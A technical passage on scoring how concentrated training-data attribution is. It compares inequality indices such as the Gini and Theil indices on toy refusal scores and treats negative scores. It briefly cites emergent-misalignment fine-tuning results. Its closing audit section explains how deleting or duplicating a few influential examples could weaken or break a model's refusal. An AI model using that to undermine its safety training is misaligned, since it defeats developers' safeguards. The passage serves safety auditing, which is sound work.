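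The earlier Lorenz curve was drawn from the scores 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12. The curve for 2, 2, 3, 4 and 9 is higher at every point between the ends, so every index in the class ranks the first list as more concentrated. The curve for 0.1, 3, 3, 4 and 9.9 crosses the first one, because its top example is less dominant but its bottom example has almost nothing. The Gini coefficient is higher for the first list than for this one (0.50 against 0.41), but the mean logarithmic deviation, which is especially sensitive to tiny scores, is lower (0.47 against 0.67). An auditor looking for a few dominant examples would prefer the Gini here, since nearly worthless examples are of no interest. It therefore makes sense to plot the curves before choosing an index, and to debate the choice only if they cross.

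### Decomposability by group

One further rule narrows the class a good deal. Training data usually comes from several sources, such as safety conversations, general chat and code, and an auditor may want to know whether the scores are concentrated in one source or in a few examples within each. Suppose the examples fall into groups, where group *g* has scores $s_g$, size $n_g$ and mean score $\mu_g$. An index is additively decomposable if

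$$C(s) = \sum_g w_g\, C(s_g) + B,$$

where the weights $w_g$ depend only on the groups' sizes and means, and *B* is the value the index would have if every example scored its group's mean. The sum is the concentration within groups, and *B* is the concentration between them.

Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived every index that splits up this way under fairly weak conditions. The scale-invariant ones form a single family with one adjustable parameter, which includes the squared coefficient of variation and Theil's two measures, the Theil index and the mean logarithmic deviation. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that the overall value be some function of each group's size, mean and inequality. This weaker requirement adds only rescaled versions of the decomposable indices.

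The Gini coefficient fails even the weaker condition. A group of three examples scoring 1, 4 and 7 has the same mean (4) and Gini coefficient (one third) as a group scoring 2, 2 and 8. Adding two examples that score 4 each makes the overall Gini 0.24 with the first group and 0.28 with the second. The Gini of the whole dataset therefore can't be calculated from just the size, mean and Gini of each data source.

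Shorrocks's family includes Theil's two formulas. *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures* (1979) proves that they are the only decomposable indices whose within-group weights add up to a constant, which makes the within-group part a true average. The Theil index weights each group by its share of the total score, and the mean logarithmic deviation weights it by its share of the examples. The mean logarithmic deviation is infinite if any example scores zero, as many training examples may, so the Theil index is the practical choice.

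The split affects what a developer does next. If safety conversations all score alike, and everything else scores alike at a lower level, then all the concentration is between groups. Searching for special examples would be pointless, and the developer has to decide whether to keep, shrink or protect the safety set as a whole. If most of the concentration is within the safety set, a few conversations there deserve individual attention. However, grouping near-copies together does not solve the problem with anonymity, because the between-group part uses each group's *mean* score, and fifty identical copies have the same mean as one.

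## Which concentration index answers which question?

A whole class of indices satisfies the rules, and a few that violate a rule by design are also useful. In *Handbook on Inequality Measurement for Country Studies*, Shifa and Ranchhod (2026) advise researchers to choose partly by the question they want to answer. For instance, a researcher who wants to know how much of South Africa's income inequality lies between racial groups needs an index that can be split by group. The same advice applies to choosing an index for attribution scores.

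One small example will serve for every index. Suppose an auditor has scored the same ten training examples for two behaviors:

- Scores A, for refusing to help with forgery: 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0
- Scores B, for refusing to help with malware: 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Both lists add up to 10. In A, a single example has half the total. In B, no example has more than a quarter, but six of the ten have zero. The standard indices give different results for which refusal is more concentrated.

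In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the score of example *i*, *n* is the number of examples, $\mu$ is the mean score, and $p_i = s_i / (n\mu)$ is the example's share of the total. Scores are again non-negative. Every index here depends only on the shares and not on their order, so all satisfy scale invariance and anonymity.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the line of equality. It also equals

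$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} |s_i - s_j|.$$

Shifa and Ranchhod point out that, by this formula, twice the Gini times the mean equals the expected difference between two randomly chosen members of the population. That difference is 1.2 for both A and B, so both have a Gini of 0.60. For comparison, Shifa and Ranchhod calculate a Gini of 0.70 for incomes in South Africa in 2008, when the richest tenth received 57 percent of all income.

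A version based on ranks is easier to compute. With the scores in ascending order, so that $s_{(1)}$ is the lowest,

$$G = \frac{2\sum_k k\, s_{(k)}}{n^2\mu} - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

For A, the five 1s contribute 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 35 and the top example contributes 50, so the sum is 85. For B, the sum is 2.5 × (7 + 8 + 9 + 10) = 85. Both lists therefore give 170/100 − 1.1 = 0.60.

The Gini satisfies all the core rules but cannot be split by source. By the rank formula, shifting an amount δ from the example at rank *j* to the one at a lower rank *i*, without changing the order, lowers the Gini by $2\delta(j-i)/(n^2\mu)$. The effect of a given shift therefore depends on the distance in rank between the two examples, not on the sizes of their scores. Accordingly, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) lists among the Gini's limitations that it responds differently to transfers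 in the tails and in the middle of a distribution.

For training data this is a serious weakness. If a tenth of the total score moves from the top example to the runner-up in a set of 100,000, and the order stays the same, the Gini falls by only 0.000002 because the two are one rank apart. A behavior that depends equally on fifty of the examples has a Gini of 0.9995, and one that depends on a single example has a Gini of 0.99999. A Gini near 1 shows that most examples have almost no score, but it is close to useless for finding out how the score is divided among the rest.

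### Top shares

The top share is the fraction of the total score held by the highest-scoring fraction *q* of examples. It equals $1 - L(1-q)$, where *L* is the Lorenz curve. The top tenth, which is one example here, holds 50 percent of the score in A and 25 percent in B.

Nothing else in this section is so easy to explain to a stranger, but the answer depends on the cut-off:

| Examples counted | Share in A | Share in B |
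|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Top 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Top 3 | 70% | 75% |
| Top 4 | 80% | 100% |

A is more concentrated when the cut-off is one or two examples, and B is when it is three or four. An auditor who picks the cut-off after seeing the scores can get either result.

Whether top shares are replication invariant depends on how the auditor sets the cut-off. Duplicating the dataset leaves the share of the top 1 percent unchanged but lowers the share of the top hundred examples. Adding irrelevant examples leaves the share of the top hundred unchanged and often raises the share of the top 1 percent.

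Some economists prefer the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the top tenth by that of the bottom 40 percent. Shifa and Ranchhod put it at 12.4 for South Africa in 2008. The ratio works poorly for attribution because the bottom 40 percent of examples may all have scores of zero, as they do in both A and B, and the ratio would then require dividing by zero.

### The Theil index and its family

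The generalized entropy indices form a family with one adjustable parameter, α:

$$GE(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{s_i}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha} - 1\right].$$

This is the decomposable family that Shorrocks derived. GE(2) is half the squared coefficient of variation. At α = 1 and α = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but it approaches a definite limit in each case. The limit at 1 is the Theil index,

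$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{s_i}{\mu}\ln\frac{s_i}{\mu} = \sum_i p_i \ln (n p_i),$$

and the limit at 0 is the mean logarithmic deviation,

$$GE(0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{\mu}{s_i}.$$

B is more concentrated than A by the Theil index but less concentrated by GE(2). Examples that score zero add nothing to the Theil index, because $x \ln x$ approaches zero as *x* does. In A, the five examples that score 1 also add nothing, because their scores equal the average, which makes the logarithm zero. Only the top example contributes, so the index is 0.5 × ln 5 = 0.80. In B, each of the four relevant examples has a quarter of the total and 2.5 times the average score, so the index is ln 2.5 = 0.92. GE(2) is 1.00 for A and 0.75 for B.

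Whichever α the auditor chooses, the index obeys the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication invariance as long as every score is positive. The parameter controls which part of the distribution matters most. According to a World Bank *Technical Note* on inequality measures, values of α near 0 make the index sensitive to the lower end and high values make it sensitive to the upper end, while the Theil index is equally sensitive throughout. Looking at a very small transfer δ from a score $s_j$ to a lower score $s_i$ makes this precise:

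- GE(2) falls by $\delta\,(s_j - s_i)/(n\mu^2)$, which depends on the gap between the scores.
- The Theil index falls by $\delta \ln (s_j/s_i)/(n\mu)$, which depends on their ratio.
- The mean logarithmic deviation falls by $\delta\,(1/s_i - 1/s_j)/n$, which depends on the gap between their reciprocals.

A transfer from a score of 20 to a score of 10 changes GE(2) ten times as much as an equal transfer from a score of 2 to a score of 1. The two transfers have the same effect on the Theil index. For the mean logarithmic deviation, the transfer between the low scores has ten times the effect of the transfer between the high scores.

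The Theil index has an awkward scale because it runs from 0 to ln *n*, which is 2.3 for ten examples and 11.5 for 100,000. Bellù and Liberati (2006), in *Describing Income Inequality*, suggest dividing by ln *n* to get a number between 0 and 1. On that scale A scores 0.35. However, the rescaled index is no longer replication invariant. Duplicating each of the ten examples leaves the Theil index at 0.80 but increases ln *n*, so the rescaled value drops to 0.27.

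### The Atkinson index

Atkinson built his index from welfare. For incomes, it is the proportion of total income that a society could give up without losing welfare, provided it shared the rest equally. The answer depends on how much the society dislikes inequality, which a parameter ε expresses:

$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i}{\mu}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}\right]^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

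At ε = 1, the index is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean. At ε = 0.5, the index is 0.48 for A and 0.60 for B.

Training examples have no welfare in this sense, so the Atkinson index loses its main attraction. It also adds no new rankings. *Energy Justice and Equity* (2023), a review of fairness measures for energy policy, notes that it orders distributions the same way as the generalized entropy index with α = 1 − ε. Since ε is positive, α is always below 1, the range where the entropy family responds most to low scores. Every Atkinson index with ε below 1 ranks B as more concentrated than A, and no value of ε picks out A's dominant example. Shifa and Ranchhod add that the index is not additively decomposable, so it can't divide concentration between sources as the entropy family can.

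If any score is exactly zero, the index equals 1, its maximum, for every ε ≥ 1, whatever the other scores are. At ε = 1, the index uses the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. For ε > 1, the exponent 1 − ε is negative, so a zero score makes the average inside the brackets infinite, and raising that average to the negative power 1/(1 − ε) gives zero. A zero score also makes the mean logarithmic deviation infinite, because of the term $\ln(\mu/s_i)$.

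Suppose 99,999 examples score 1 and one example scores 0. The scores are almost perfectly even, and the Gini coefficient is 0.00001. But the Atkinson index with ε = 1 is 1, the same as if only one example had a nonzero score.

Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers does not help because, as Bellù and Liberati observe, the mean logarithmic deviation then depends on how tiny those numbers are. It is 2.6 if the four zeros in A become 0.001, and 5.4 if they become 0.000001. The Theil index barely changes in either case.

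Software can hide the problem by leaving indices out. Jenkins's *INEQDEC0*, a program for analyzing data that contain zeros or negative values, keeps the Gini coefficient and GE(2) but drops most of the indices in its parent program. It doesn't need to drop the Theil index for data with zeros but no negative values, because the index can be computed by treating 0 × ln 0 as 0.

### The effective number and the Hoyer index

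In symbols, the Herfindahl index (also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index) and the effective number are

$$H = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{H}.$$

*H* is the chance that two points of score, picked at random with replacement, belong to the same example. With *k* equal contributors, that chance is 1/*k* and the effective number is *k*. For A, *H* is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number is 3.3. For B, *H* is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so the effective number is 4. By this measure, A is more concentrated.

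Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. The top example in A has half the total score but contributes five sixths of *H*. When *n* is fixed, *H* ranks score lists the same way GE(2) does, because $H = (1 + 2\,GE(2))/n$. It also satisfies the transfer principle.

Machine-learning researchers know the same formula as the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses it to estimate how many dimensions a set of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) effectively spans. The analysis also includes a second count based on entropy, and it warns that the two can differ when many small values make up a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to that tail. For attribution shares, the entropy-based count is

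$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The entropy-based effective number is 4.5 for A and 4.0 for B. This reverses the order given by squared shares, because the five small scores in A matter more to the entropy than to the sum of squares. Anyone who reports an "effective number" should therefore say which formula they used. Here the term always means the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares.

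The Hoyer index converts the effective number to a scale from 0, when all scores are equal, to 1, when one example has everything:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

The Hoyer index is 0.62 for A and 0.54 for B. Since *n* is the same for both, it must rank them in the same order of concentration as the effective number does. Adding irrelevant examples raises the Hoyer index but not the effective number. Hurley and Rickard found that the Hoyer index fails only one of their six tests, invariance to copying, and nearly passes that one when there are many values. Making *m* copies of the data multiplies both *n* and the effective number by *m*. After the common factor cancels, the only change to the formula is that the 1 in the denominator becomes $1/\sqrt{m}$. Doubling the data lowers A's index from 0.62 to 0.54 with ten examples, but would lower the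 index by less than a tenth of a percent with 100,000.

The Hoyer index also separates highly concentrated cases better than the Gini coefficient does. The Hoyer index is 0.98 when 50 of 100,000 examples contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, and 0.93 when 500 do. The corresponding Gini coefficients are 0.9995 and 0.995.

### Why A and B change places

This table shows the results for the ten original scores, the same scores with 90 irrelevant examples added, and two copies of the original ten.

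| Index | A | B | A + 90 zeros | B + 90 zeros | A copied | B copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of top tenth | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Theil index | 0.80 | 0.92 | 3.11 | 3.22 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| GE(2) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
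| Effective number | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Hoyer index | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

A lower effective number means more concentration, while for every other row a higher value does.

The indices disagree on the original ten scores because the Lorenz curves cross. A's curve stays at zero for the first 40 percent of examples, climbs slowly to 50 percent of the total score at the ninth example, and then jumps to 100 percent at the tenth. B's curve stays at zero through the first 60 percent and then climbs steeply in a straight line. The two curves cross at about 73 percent of the examples, where each has reached a third of the total score.

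A's curve is higher to the left of the crossing, because fewer of its examples have a share of zero, and lower to the right, because of its dominant example. The two regions between the curves have equal areas, so the Gini coefficients match. *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) criticizes such indices in general because very different kinds of inequality can produce the same value, and the value doesn't show where in the population the inequality lies.

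An index that responds mainly to high scores, such as GE(2), gives more weight to the right-hand region and ranks A as more concentrated, while one that responds more to low scores gives more weight to the left-hand region and ranks B higher. Within the GE family, the order switches at an α of about 1.35, so the Theil index (α = 1) ranks B as more concentrated.

Both rankings are valid. A is more concentrated if the auditor is worried about one dominant example, while B is more concentrated if the auditor is worried that few examples contribute at all.

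### Irrelevant data and exact zeros

The padded columns illustrate a simple formula. If a set of *n* examples has Gini coefficient *G*, and irrelevant examples bring the number up to *N*, the new coefficient is

$$G' = 1 - (1 - G)\frac{n}{N}.$$

Adding irrelevant examples raises the Gini coefficient *G* because it shrinks the area under the Lorenz curve, which equals (1 − *G*)/2. The added examples go at the bottom of the ranking, where the curve is flat at zero. If they increase the number of examples from *n* to *N*, they compress the original curve into the last *n*/*N* of the horizontal axis without changing its height, which multiplies the area by *n*/*N*. For both A and B, *G* becomes 1 − 0.4 × 10/100 = 0.96. The Theil index also rises, by ln(*N*/*n*), while the effective numbers stay at 3.3 and 4.

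The same formula yields a lower bound on the Gini. Let *z* be the share of examples that score exactly zero, and let $G_+$ be the Gini coefficient of the remaining examples on their own. Treat the zeros as padding, so that *n*/*N* is 1 − *z*. Then

$$G = 1 - (1 - G_+)(1 - z) = z + (1 - z)\,G_+.$$

Since $G_+$ cannot be negative, the Gini is never lower than the share of exact zeros. B has 60 percent zeros and a Gini of 0.60, the minimum possible for that share, because its non-zero scores are all equal. A has 40 percent zeros, and its six non-zero scores have a Gini of one third, so its overall Gini is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.60. The two lists have the same Gini but different shares of zeros, so reporting both numbers is enough to tell them apart.

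The bound is also a quick check on published figures. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) summarize attribution scores for several language models by the share of exact zeros, the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and the number of non-zero scores. Their method favors solutions in which most examples score exactly zero. For four models that they pretrained on more than a million examples, both the share of zeros and the share of the top tenth round to 100 percent. Readers can't use those rounded figures to distinguish between the models or to tell whether a dozen examples are influential or a thousand. The number of non-zero scores, which has a median between 53 and 56 per query, is far more informative.

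The Gini coefficients for these models run from 0.988 to 0.998, which is too low. With about 54 non-zero scores among more than a million, the coefficient must exceed 0.9999. The average may include a few of the 500 queries that had only zero scores and were assigned a Gini of 0, though this is only a guess.

A larger discrepancy appears for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of about 252,000 examples on which Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small model. They report that 68 percent of the scores are zero and that the Gini is 0.12, but these figures cannot both describe the full set of scores. The most likely explanation is that the Gini covers only the non-zero scores. In that case, the coefficient for the whole dataset is 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.12, or about 0.72, which means the scores are quite unequal rather than nearly equal, as they would be with a Gini of 0.12.

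The top tenth's share, 18 percent, supports this explanation. Only 32 percent of the examples have a non-zero score, so the top tenth of the whole dataset contains nearly a third of those examples and must hold at least 31 percent of the total score, not 18.

It is legitimate to calculate a Gini coefficient without zeros if it is labeled that way. The World Bank's *Metadata Glossary* gives the Gini coefficient without zero incomes its own name and code. For attribution, the full Gini depends heavily on how many examples are irrelevant, while $G_+$, which leaves out the zeros, measures inequality among the relevant ones.

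### Splitting the Theil index by source

Suppose the first five examples in A are safety conversations, with scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the last five are general chat, with scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The Theil index divides into a part within the sources and a part between them:

$$T = \sum_g S_g T_g + \sum_g S_g \ln\frac{S_g}{n_g/n}.$$

Here $S_g$ is source *g*'s share of the total score, $n_g/n$ is its share of the examples, and $T_g$ is the Theil index of the scores within that source.

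The safety conversations have 90 percent of the score and half the examples, and the chat examples have the other 10 percent and the other half. The part between sources is therefore

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37.$$

Within the safety conversations, the Theil index is 0.31. Within the chat examples, it is ln 5 = 1.61, the maximum for five examples, because one example has the group's entire score. Weighting each group's index by its share of the total score gives a within-group part of 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.44. The within-group and between-group parts add up to the overall index of 0.80, allowing for rounding.

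An auditor should be cautious about concluding that differences within sources matter slightly more, partly because the two parts have different maximums. With two sources of equal size, the part between sources can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, whereas the part within sources can reach 1.61. The observed between-source value of 0.37 is more than half its maximum, so an example's source matters a great deal here.

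The split also depends on the index. GE(2) decomposes exactly too, but it weights the sources differently. For the same scores, it puts 0.32 between sources and 0.68 within them, so the between-source share falls from 46 percent to 32 percent. GE(2) gives more weight to the one score of 5, which stands out from the scores of the other safety conversations.

It also helps to check how much each source contributes to the within-source part. The chat data account for only a tenth of the total score but contribute 0.16 of the 0.44, all because of a single example with a score of 1. A developer who searches the chat data for special examples because of that number would find one, but it would be no more influential than four of the safety conversations.

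### Matching the index to the question

All the indices in this table are scale-invariant, so the columns cover the properties on which they differ.

| Index | After a transfer from a higher to a lower score | After copying the data | After adding irrelevant examples | Splits by source | Responds most to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Falls | Same | Rises | No | Transfers across many ranks |
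| Top share (fixed fraction) | Falls or stays | Same | Rises or stays | No | Score crossing the cut-off |
| Theil index | Falls | Same | Rises | Yes | Ratios, at any level |
| GE(2) | Falls | Same | Rises | Yes | The highest scores |
| Atkinson, ε below 1 | Falls | Same | Rises | No | The lowest scores |
| Sum of squared shares | Falls | Halves | Same | Through GE(2) | The highest scores |
| Hoyer index | Falls | Falls slightly | Rises | No | The highest scores |

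When an auditor compares two behaviors on one dataset, the choice of index matters little unless the Lorenz curves cross. If they cross, the effective number is better for an auditor looking for dominant examples. The Gini is a poor way to decide which behavior is more concentrated in that case, as A and B show, and anyone who reports it should also report the share of zeros.

When two corpora differ in size, the right index depends on why they differ. If one is a random sample of the other, the Gini or the Theil index is better, because the effective number will shrink roughly in proportion to the sample. If one is larger because it contains more irrelevant material, the effective number is safer. Often both reasons apply, and the auditor can then remove the examples that score zero from both corpora before comparing them, and report how many were removed.

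The effective number can badly mislead an auditor who uses it to decide how many examples to inspect. Suppose one example has 10 percent of the score and 99,999 others share the rest equally. The effective number is about 100, but the top hundred examples together have only 10.1 percent of the score, so reading them all would reveal little more than reading the first. A single large share keeps the effective number low, because it can never exceed one divided by the square of the largest share.

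A more direct method is to use the Lorenz curve to find the smallest number of examples that together hold a chosen share of the score. Half the score is held by one example in A and two in B, and 90 percent by five in A and four in B. Reporting the count for two or three shares helps the auditor plan the workload. Only retraining can establish how many examples would have to be removed to end the behavior.

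The Theil index can be decomposed by source, so it is suited to finding out which source matters. With only two sources, a simpler comparison may be enough. The safety conversations in A make up 50 percent of the examples and have 90 percent of the score, and a developer deciding which dataset to protect needs little more than that. The decomposition is more useful with a dozen sources, where no single pair of percentages describes them all.

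## What should be done with examples that push against the behavior?

The indices compared so far all assume that no score is negative, but some attribution scores are. Fine-tuning data usually contains both refusals of dangerous requests and helpful answers to requests that only sound dangerous. The refusals tend to make a model refuse more, while the helpful answers tend to make it comply more. The sign of an example's score shows which effect it has.

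Economists also encounter negative incomes, but they are rare. Hlasny, Ceriani and Verme (2020), in *Bottom incomes and the measurement of poverty and inequality*, found some negative incomes in 229 of 354 household surveys, but these exceeded 1 percent of nonzero incomes in only 12 surveys. Among influence scores, the negative share can be near half. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), which uses influence scores to find how little data one could drop to overturn a statistical result, predicts that share for a simple regression. At an exact minimum of the training loss, influence scores also sum to zero, so the positive and negative scores have equal total magnitude.

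### What a negative score means

An example's score is relative to the rest of the data, so a negative score does not mean that the example teaches the opposite of the behavior. In the sample-mean case, the data point 4 had a negative score because it was below the mean of 5 and so pulled the mean down. Likewise, an example with a negative score for refusing makes the model less likely to refuse than the rest of the data would have made it.

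In the main emergent-misalignment experiments of Paulo and colleagues, every training example was bad career advice. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 45 percent to almost 55 percent, so those examples had been holding the rate down. Yet training on low-scoring examples alone still produced a misaligned model. They probably caused misalignment too, but weakly, and diluted the examples that caused it more strongly.

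The sign of an example's influence also depends on the behavior function, and the example's label predicts it poorly. Habibi and colleagues estimated how single training steps change the link between refusal and features inside a model. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened refusal's link to the feature for violent scenes but weakened its link to the one for copyright requests. For a feature that responds to descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, all 200 training pairs pushed toward refusal, including the 100 with helpful answers.

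### Where the income indices fail

Suppose four training examples have scores of 6, 4, −4 and −5 for refusing a request. The total is 1, so their shares are 600, 400, −400 and −500 percent. The Theil index needs the logarithm of each share, and the Atkinson index with ε = 0.5 needs the square root, but neither is defined for negative numbers. *Dealing with Negative Observations While Calculating Inequalities* (Rychlicki, Kozaczewska and Jastrzębski, 2023) therefore rules out both indices for such data. The effective number can still be calculated, but it comes to 0.01 contributors.

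The Gini coefficient can be calculated too. The differences over all ordered pairs of scores add up to 82 and the mean is 0.25, so

$$G = \frac{82}{2 \times 4^2 \times 0.25} = 10.25.$$

The Lorenz curve plots the running total of the scores, starting from the lowest, which here goes −5, −9, −5, 1. The curve therefore drops far below the horizontal axis before it climbs to 1, and the area between the curve and the diagonal is much larger than the triangle that normally contains that area.

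A Gini of 10.25 is hard to interpret and very unstable. If the last score were −5.9 instead of −5, the total would be 0.1 and the Gini would be 109. The Gini is undefined when the total is exactly zero. If the auditor measured compliance instead of refusal, every sign would flip and the Gini would be −10.25.

Of the 10.25, 9.5 arises because the proponents (the examples with positive scores) and the opponents push the behavior in opposite directions, which has nothing to do with concentration. The difference between the two proponents contributes 0.5, and the difference between the two opponents contributes 0.25. These figures come from a formula by Hlasny and colleagues that splits the Gini between negative and non-negative values.

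Quick ways to remove the minus signs give very different results. Taking absolute values turns the list into 6, 4, 4 and 5, with a Gini of 0.09. Setting the negatives to zero gives 6, 4, 0 and 0, with a Gini of 0.55. Dropping them leaves 6 and 4, with a Gini of 0.10. The two added zeros account for the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.55, since the earlier formula for irrelevant data gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55.

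### How economists repair the Gini coefficient

The ordinary Gini divides the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve by the area of the triangle under the diagonal. With negative values, part of the area in the numerator lies below the axis, outside the triangle. In 1982, Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed adding that part to the denominator as well, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Berrebi and Silber corrected the formula in 1985 for cases where the running total returns to zero partway through one person's income. This happens with the four scores, where it takes five sixths of the top score to bring the running total from −5 back to zero.

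*The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) adapts the corrected index to finite lists. Its version equals 1, the maximum, whenever the running total stays at or below zero until the last value. Our four scores therefore get a 1, although the top example is only 1.5 times as strong as the runner-up. A list of five values of −2 and one of 30 also gets a 1, as does a list of one −10, four zeros and one 30. Transfers from higher values to lower ones can turn the second list into the first, so the first should have a lower index. The index also requires a positive total, which an auditor can't count on.

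Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, chose a different maximum. Let $T_+$ be the sum of the positive scores and $T_-$ the sum of the negative ones without their minus signs. The most unequal arrangement, in their view, gives all of $T_+$ to one example and all of $-T_-$ to another, and leaves the rest at zero. Dividing the ordinary Gini by its value for that arrangement gives

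$$G_{\text{RSV}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j|}{2(n-1)(T_+ + T_-)}.$$

For the four scores, the index is 82/(2 × 3 × 19) = 0.72. The formula no longer includes the net total, so the index can be computed even when the scores cancel exactly, and flipping every sign does not change it.

The index does break the transfer principle. If 5 points move from the top example to the bottom one, the scores become 1, 4, −4 and 0, and the index rises to 0.93. The sum of the differences falls from 82 to 50, but the sum of the absolute scores falls proportionally more, from 19 to 9. For attribution, this may be the right result, because the transfer nearly neutralizes two strong examples and leaves two others with most of the influence, which an auditor would call more concentrated. The transfer principle made sense for transfers that spread a total around, but moving points from a positive score to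 a negative one cancels influence.

| Treatment | Gini for 6, 4, −4, −5 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 | The range from 0 to 1, and any value at a total of zero |
| Chen, Tsaur and Rhai, corrected (finite version) | 1 | Response to some transfers, and any use when the total is negative |
| Raffinetti and colleagues | 0.72 | The transfer principle across zero, and exact replication invariance |
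| Negatives set to zero | 0.55 | The transfer principle across zero, and the strength of the opponents |
| Negatives dropped | 0.10 | The same, and the number of opponents |
| Absolute values | 0.09 | The transfer principle across zero, and the direction of each score |

The loss of replication invariance is trivial in a large dataset, since it comes from dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The transfer problem is larger, because zeroing the negatives can hide a big redistribution, as De Battisti and colleagues prove. In our example, moving nine tenths of each positive score to the negative scores transfers 9 points and brings both negatives up to zero. The scores become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, but the zeroed Gini is still 0.55.

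De Battisti and colleagues advise dropping negative values when they make up less than 1 percent of the data, setting them to zero between 1 and 5 percent, and using the Raffinetti index above that. Attribution scores are usually more than 5 percent negative, but the Raffinetti index has a drawback for them that matters less for incomes. If every example has the same strength and half push each way, the index is about 0.5, even though no example stands out. It would be 0 if they all pushed the same way. A middling value can therefore mean either moderate concentration or an even split between two sides. De Battisti and colleagues also say that with negative values the ordinary Gini measures variability, not concentration.

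### What attribution researchers do instead

Attribution researchers mostly avoid these repairs. Grosse and colleagues keep only the positive scores when reporting top shares, and Dagli and colleagues take absolute values. Absolute values are reasonable for measuring how few examples matter in either direction, but an auditor who wants to weaken or protect a refusal needs the signs to know which examples to delete and which to keep.

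Another option is to treat proponents and opponents as two distributions. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, do this when they test attribution methods. They delete the strongest proponents of a prediction, retrain, and check that the model's score for the correct class falls. Separately, they delete the strongest opponents and check that it rises. For our four scores, this gives a total of 10 and an effective number of 1.9 on one side, and a total of 9 and an effective number of 2.0 on the other, which describes the list far better than any single figure in the table.

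### Small pushes that cancel

Splitting the scores by sign does not solve what Yeh and colleagues call the cancellation effect, in which the absolute values of the scores add up to far more than the scores do.

Suppose fifty of 100,000 examples each have a score of 1, and every other example has a score of +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The small scores nearly cancel, typically summing to about 3 or −3, so the fifty examples supply nearly all of the net total. But roughly half of the small scores are positive, and these add up to about 500, so the fifty make up only 9 percent of the positive total, and the effective number of proponents is about 5,500. Using absolute values lowers their share to 5 percent. If the same fifty were among a million examples, they would make up only 1 percent of the positive total.

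Grosse and colleagues write that their own positive-only figures may understate concentration, because clipping the scores at zero overstates part of the distribution if that part behaves like a random walk. They know of no good way to correct for this.

Some of the cancellation comes from the attribution method. Yeh and colleagues studied TracIn, which compares gradients at several points saved during training, on a small news classifier. The classifier had 21,222 parameters, not counting word embeddings, and 102 of them were biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input. Almost every training example pushes on a bias, but the pushes cancel and the bias barely moves. Their cancellation ratio, which divides the total size of the pushes by the distance the parameters moved, was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights.

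Leaving the 102 biases out of the calculation made the scores much better. Deleting the top proponents then lowered the model's score for the correct class by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.036 before, and deleting the top opponents raised it by 0.046, compared with 0.011. So a flat distribution of scores may partly be due to which parameters the researcher included.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel because the examples have real, opposing effects. If the small positive scores in the toy case are accurate, deleting all 50,000 or so of those examples would weaken the refusal ten times as much as deleting the fifty. Deleting them would have no systematic effect if the scores are estimation error, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is true.

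### Auditing a refusal

An audit of a refusal works best with separate distributions for proponents and opponents, because both affect how secure the refusal is. If influence is concentrated in a few proponents, deleting them might weaken the refusal. If it is concentrated in a few opponents, deleting them might strengthen the refusal, and adding a few extra copies of them might break it. In results from Paulo and colleagues, removing the lowest-scoring fifth of examples changed the misalignment rate by about twice as much as removing the highest-scoring fifth, so looking at only one end of the ranking can miss the larger effect.

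To measure fragility, though, the auditor should compare the scores with how far the behavior function would have to fall before the model complied, rather than dividing by a total. If the refusal's log-probability is 8 higher than the compliant answer's, the auditor can add up the largest positive scores until they reach 8 and count the examples. Examples that push against the refusal don't affect this count, because nobody trying to end the refusal would delete them.

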